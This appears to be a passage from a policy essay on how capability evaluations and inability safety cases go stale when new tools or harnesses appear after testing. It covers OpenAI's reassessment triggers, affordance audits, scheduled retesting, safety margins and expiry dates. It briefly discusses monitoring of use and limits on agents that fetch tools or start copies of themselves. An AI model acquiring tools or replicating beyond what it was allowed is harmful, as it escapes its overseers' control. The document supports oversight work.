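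Gains from new tools can also come in jumps. An average rise of 3 points a month could mean 11 months with no gain and then a tool that adds 36 points, as much as a new harness added for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The months in the table are therefore averages, and the release of a single tool could eliminate a developer's whole margin in a day.

### Models that gained tools after testing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and ChatGPT later gained browsing, plugins and code execution. Boiko and colleagues, who worked outside the company, went further that year by building an agent from several copies of GPT-4. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, the agent could search the web, read the manuals for its laboratory equipment, write and run code, and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. Given a single request, such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", it could look up the chemistry,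 plan a procedure, and write both the robot's code and instructions for human helpers. It could also interpret the results and find faults in its own code. It synthesised several substances.

Someone who had tested GPT-4 in a chat window could have correctly reported that it could not carry out a chemistry experiment. The people who built the agent ran the new test and chose to publish it. Nobody could have predicted its result from a low score before the robot was connected, because no language model can handle liquids without equipment. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that when no model can do a task without the tool, it makes no sense to ask how much extra training would have produced the same gain.

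An older model can also outperform its successor if it has better tools. Davidson and colleagues cite a harness called LATS, which tries out many possible solutions to a problem, for example by running code, and uses the results to decide which to pursue. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with basic prompting. The harness could examine five candidates at each of eight stages and call the model twice for each, so it used about 80 times as much computing power per problem. The gain therefore came from running code, a better harness and much more computing power. But anyone who had stopped worrying about GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was stronger would have overlooked what GPT-3.5 could do with these additions.

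In other cases, the developer changes the model and its tools together. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined the web research of an earlier OpenAI product, deep research, with the ability to operate a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology. OpenAI had also given the model new training, so the designation doesn't show what the tools contributed.

An evaluator with access to both models could try to separate the two effects by testing every combination, with results such as these (again invented):

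| Model | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| Newly trained model | 31% | 48% |

The new tools alone add 6 points and the new training alone adds 11, but together they add 28. The remaining 11 points appear only when the model has both the tools and the training, perhaps because it learned to use those tools in training. Further testing could not attribute those 11 points to one cause or the other. This division hardly matters for a safety decision, because the system people can use scores 48%, but it does matter for predicting how an older model would perform with the same tools.

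In 2026, OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with a changed harness but no new tools. It had a good reason to publish the result, because the official harness had made its model look weak. A developer has much less reason to look for evidence that a model it has already released is more dangerous than it reported.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

*Safety Cases* (2024) defines an inability argument as an argument that AI systems "are not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting". The settings that count as realistic change over time, because an attack that depends on unwritten software becomes realistic once someone writes that software.

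AISI said in its plans for safety case research that arguments based on capability evaluations were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the abilities needed to cause them. Developers have relied on such arguments in other areas too. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that, in the areas it tracked, they were safe to release.

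The most detailed attempt to write out an inability argument is a template for cyberattacks from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It sets out to show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards. For familiar kinds of attack, the argument has three main stages:

1. Choose the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm. One example is helping someone without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones.
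2. Choose test tasks that stand in for those attacks, such as exercises from security competitions, and work out what score would represent real help. To do this, evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level perform without the model.
3. Test the model and show that its score is below that level, then show that the evaluators tried hard enough. For sophisticated attackers, this means adding tools, building harnesses and fine-tuning the model until further work brings little improvement.

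A new tool weakens the third stage most, because further work may start to bring improvement again. It can also affect the second stage. For example, if the comparison group used only internet search, the score that represents real help might change once they have better software.

Goemans and colleagues include precautions against later changes. The developer watches for new kinds of attack, follows a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Evaluators monitor agent leaderboards, software repositories and new research papers to see which enhancements people are applying to similar models.

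In the template, the procedure for revising the safety case supports the claim about new kinds of attack, while the search for better enhancements supports the claim that evaluators tried hard enough. The template could therefore fail to cover a new tool that makes a familiar attack much easier. A developer using the template should probably revise the safety case whenever the search finds a tool that might have changed a test result.

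Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might happen faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Some people will also keep their improvements secret, and a state may have private data on software flaws that the evaluators lack. To allow for hidden improvements, they propose setting the threshold conservatively. They add that the safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight about future risks.

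The wider literature largely leaves open when to revise a claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for technical and policy research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests as future work that developers could adjust their confidence in a case using safety indicators they monitor after release. That would be better than treating a claim as true until someone disproves it. But the indicators would have to include new tools as well as incidents, since an attacker working in private may not cause an incident until the attack succeeds.

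### OpenAI's triggers for a new assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a new assessment when a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples of such changes are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. A browser or a terminal could easily count as a significant new feature. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the decision falls to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.

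This rule works for tools that OpenAI adds, because the company can run the assessment before launch. It doesn't apply when someone else releases a harness, since OpenAI's deployment hasn't changed. For that case, OpenAI says in the framework that it monitors changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no deadline and doesn't say how large a change must be to prompt a reassessment.

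The framework also covers small updates to a model if they bring unexpectedly large increases in capability. This is slightly circular, because OpenAI would have to test an update to discover such an increase. The same problem arises with a tool that seems minor. Several small additions could together let a model complete an attack, even if none is significant alone.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has rules for updating a Model Report, which records its assessment of a model's risks and safeguards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will complete a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its three examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems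 that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. A harness built by an outsider isn't among them, but the general rule is broad enough to cover one.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. This is a decision about a document and doesn't necessarily involve new tests. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary in any of three situations:

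- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

Whether the check covers outsiders' tools depends on what OpenAI means by "the model's capabilities". If it means what the parameters can do alone, a model that nobody retrains will never need an update, however good the tools around it become. If it means what people can do with the model and the best available tools, a new harness could count. The company's view that one round of testing gives only a lower bound fits the broader reading better, but the framework should state that reading directly.

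The exemption for a forthcoming model also has a weakness, because customers may keep using the old model even though the new one will get its own assessment, and a better harness could make the old one dangerous too. An old model with a new harness can beat its successor in a plain one, as GPT-3.5 did with LATS.

Two other provisions could help. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. When it accepts a model's risks, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. Those conditions could name specific tools, so that OpenAI knows which releases to look for. In the earlier example, OpenAI would record that it should retest the model if anyone releases a good program for helping models analyse compiled software.

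### Auditing each change of affordances

In a proposal from Apollo Research, Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone expands what a system can use to act on the world. The changes they list include new plugins, interfaces and scaffolding, wider distribution, and weaker guardrails. The audit would include a risk assessment, planning for different scenarios, and evaluations. They also recommend a new audit when a developer changes a system's retrieval database, the documents it can look things up in, because it can gain new skills from documents, as it can from prompts.

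Under this proposal, a developer could not avoid an audit by arguing that the model is unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues want more auditing as either the model's capabilities or its affordances increase. Presumably, a strong model with access to a company's network would need far more auditing than a weak model with a new calendar tool, which would need very little. Without scaling of this kind, the proposal would be hard to apply to a product that gains a new connector every week.

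An auditor can examine a change only if somebody proposes it, and a user can connect a private scanner through an API without proposing it to anyone. Sharkey and colleagues recognise that users may supply new scaffolding after release, and they recommend looking before release for the dangerous abilities it might bring out. They also suggest filtering out the prompts that known agent programs use if a regulator ever prohibits running certain models in those programs. Such a filter might stop someone who downloads a popular program, but a capable attacker could rewrite the program's prompts.

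A system can also acquire tools without a person adding them. Sharkey and colleagues want to limit a system's freedom to obtain new software, and suggest that an agent could be required to ask permission before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. A rule about individual tools therefore has little effect unless it also covers tools that can fetch others, such as a terminal with an open internet connection.

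Audits and feature rules both depend on someone knowing when a system has changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied an agent in commercial use and found that its performance also changed when its developers had recorded no release. The study doesn't attribute those changes to tools, but a firm that retested the agent only after recorded releases would have missed them.

### Testing on a schedule

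If a model stays on its developer's servers, the obvious remedy is to repeat the test regularly with any new tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that each test assume conditions somewhat worse than the current ones, which would leave some room for tools that appear before the next test.

The interval between tests has to be short enough for the developer to find out soon after a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer in the margin example tests its model every six months. The best score is 30% now and would be 48% at the next test, so the model would pass because it is below the 50% threshold. It would cross that threshold about three weeks later, and the developer would find out more than five months after that, at the following test.

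A safety margin can deal with this. The developer acts at an alert level some distance below the threshold. If the best score rises by r points a month, the developer tests every T months and needs d months to respond, the margin b has to satisfy

b ≥ r × (T + d)

If the score rises 3 points a month and the developer tests every six months and needs one month to respond, the margin has to be at least 3 × 7 = 21 points. That puts the alert level at 29%, which the model has already passed, so the developer should add safeguards now or test more often. With tests every three months, the margin falls to 3 × 4 = 12 points and the alert level rises to 38%. The model would score 39% at the next test, and the developer would still have more than three months before it reached 50%.

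Some developers have used these ideas in their policies without publishing the arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of its attempts, and the threshold as met if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described these figures as conservative and said they allowed for a safety buffer. Under its policy, Google DeepMind may test more often (reducing T in the formula) or adjust its alert threshold (increasing b) if rapid progress makes its buffer inadequate.

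*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this part of Google DeepMind's policy a score of 25%. It calls for more detail on which enhancements the company considered and how it forecast their effect. It also notes that enhancements may help reasoning models more, because those models often do better with more computation. A fixed margin based on older models might therefore be too small.

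A repeated test can mislead if the evaluator changes other things along with the tools. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a change in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the researchers adjusted for it. Evaluators should therefore rerun the old setup alongside the new one. Suppose the old setup originally scored 30%. If it scores 30% again and the new setup scores 42%, the 12-point rise probably comes from the new setup, but if both score 42%, something else has changed.

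### Expiry dates, and tools nobody sees

If a capability claim has an expiry date, the schedule for retesting is part of the claim. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that confidence in a decision decays unless someone renews the evidence, at different rates for different systems. It names integration with external tools as one source of new capabilities. It proposes a minimum strength of evidence for each decision and a new certification when the evidence falls below that minimum.

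A developer can use the margin calculation to choose when its inability claim expires. The developer in the example has 6.7 months before the best score reaches the threshold and needs one month to respond, so its claim should expire after 5.7 months. If it thinks the score could plausibly rise by 4 points a month, the claim should expire after four months. The claim would end early if a tool on the developer's list of foreseeable conditions were released.

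An expiry date has the advantage of putting the burden of retesting on whoever wants to keep relying on the claim. If nobody pays for a new test, the claim lapses, and the developer would have to restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it. Under most other rules, the claim would stand until someone noticed a problem. Developers will object to the cost of retesting, particularly for old models with few users, but they could retire those models instead.

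The remedies differ most in how they deal with tools the developer did not release:

| Remedy | What leads to action | Does it cover tools the developer did not release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on new features | OpenAI changes its own deployment | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring of elicitation techniques | OpenAI learns of a better technique | Yes, if OpenAI finds it and decides it matters |
| OpenAI's six-monthly check of Model Reports | Six months pass | Only if "capabilities" includes what outsiders' tools make possible |
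| Apollo Research's affordance audits | Someone proposes a change | Not if a user adds the tool without asking |
| Scheduled testing | The next test falls due | Yes for public tools, if evaluators add them; usually not for private ones |
| Safety margin | The score reaches the alert level | Yes, including private tools, up to the size of the margin |
| Expiry date | The date arrives | Yes, though a private tool may make the model dangerous before then |
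| Monitoring of use | The developer sees suspicious requests | Yes on its own servers, often only after an attack has begun |

Private tools are the hardest case because evaluators cannot test a tool they don't know about, so the developer has to rely on a margin and on watching how people use the model. Davidson and colleagues think developers who monitor use and respond to it may need smaller margins and less exhaustive testing. That seems right for a hosted model if the monitoring works quickly enough to stop an attack.

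For an open-weight model, a later test or an expiry date can only serve as a warning to other people. The margin has to cover every tool anyone may build while copies remain in use. In the example, a 20-point margin would last less than seven months.
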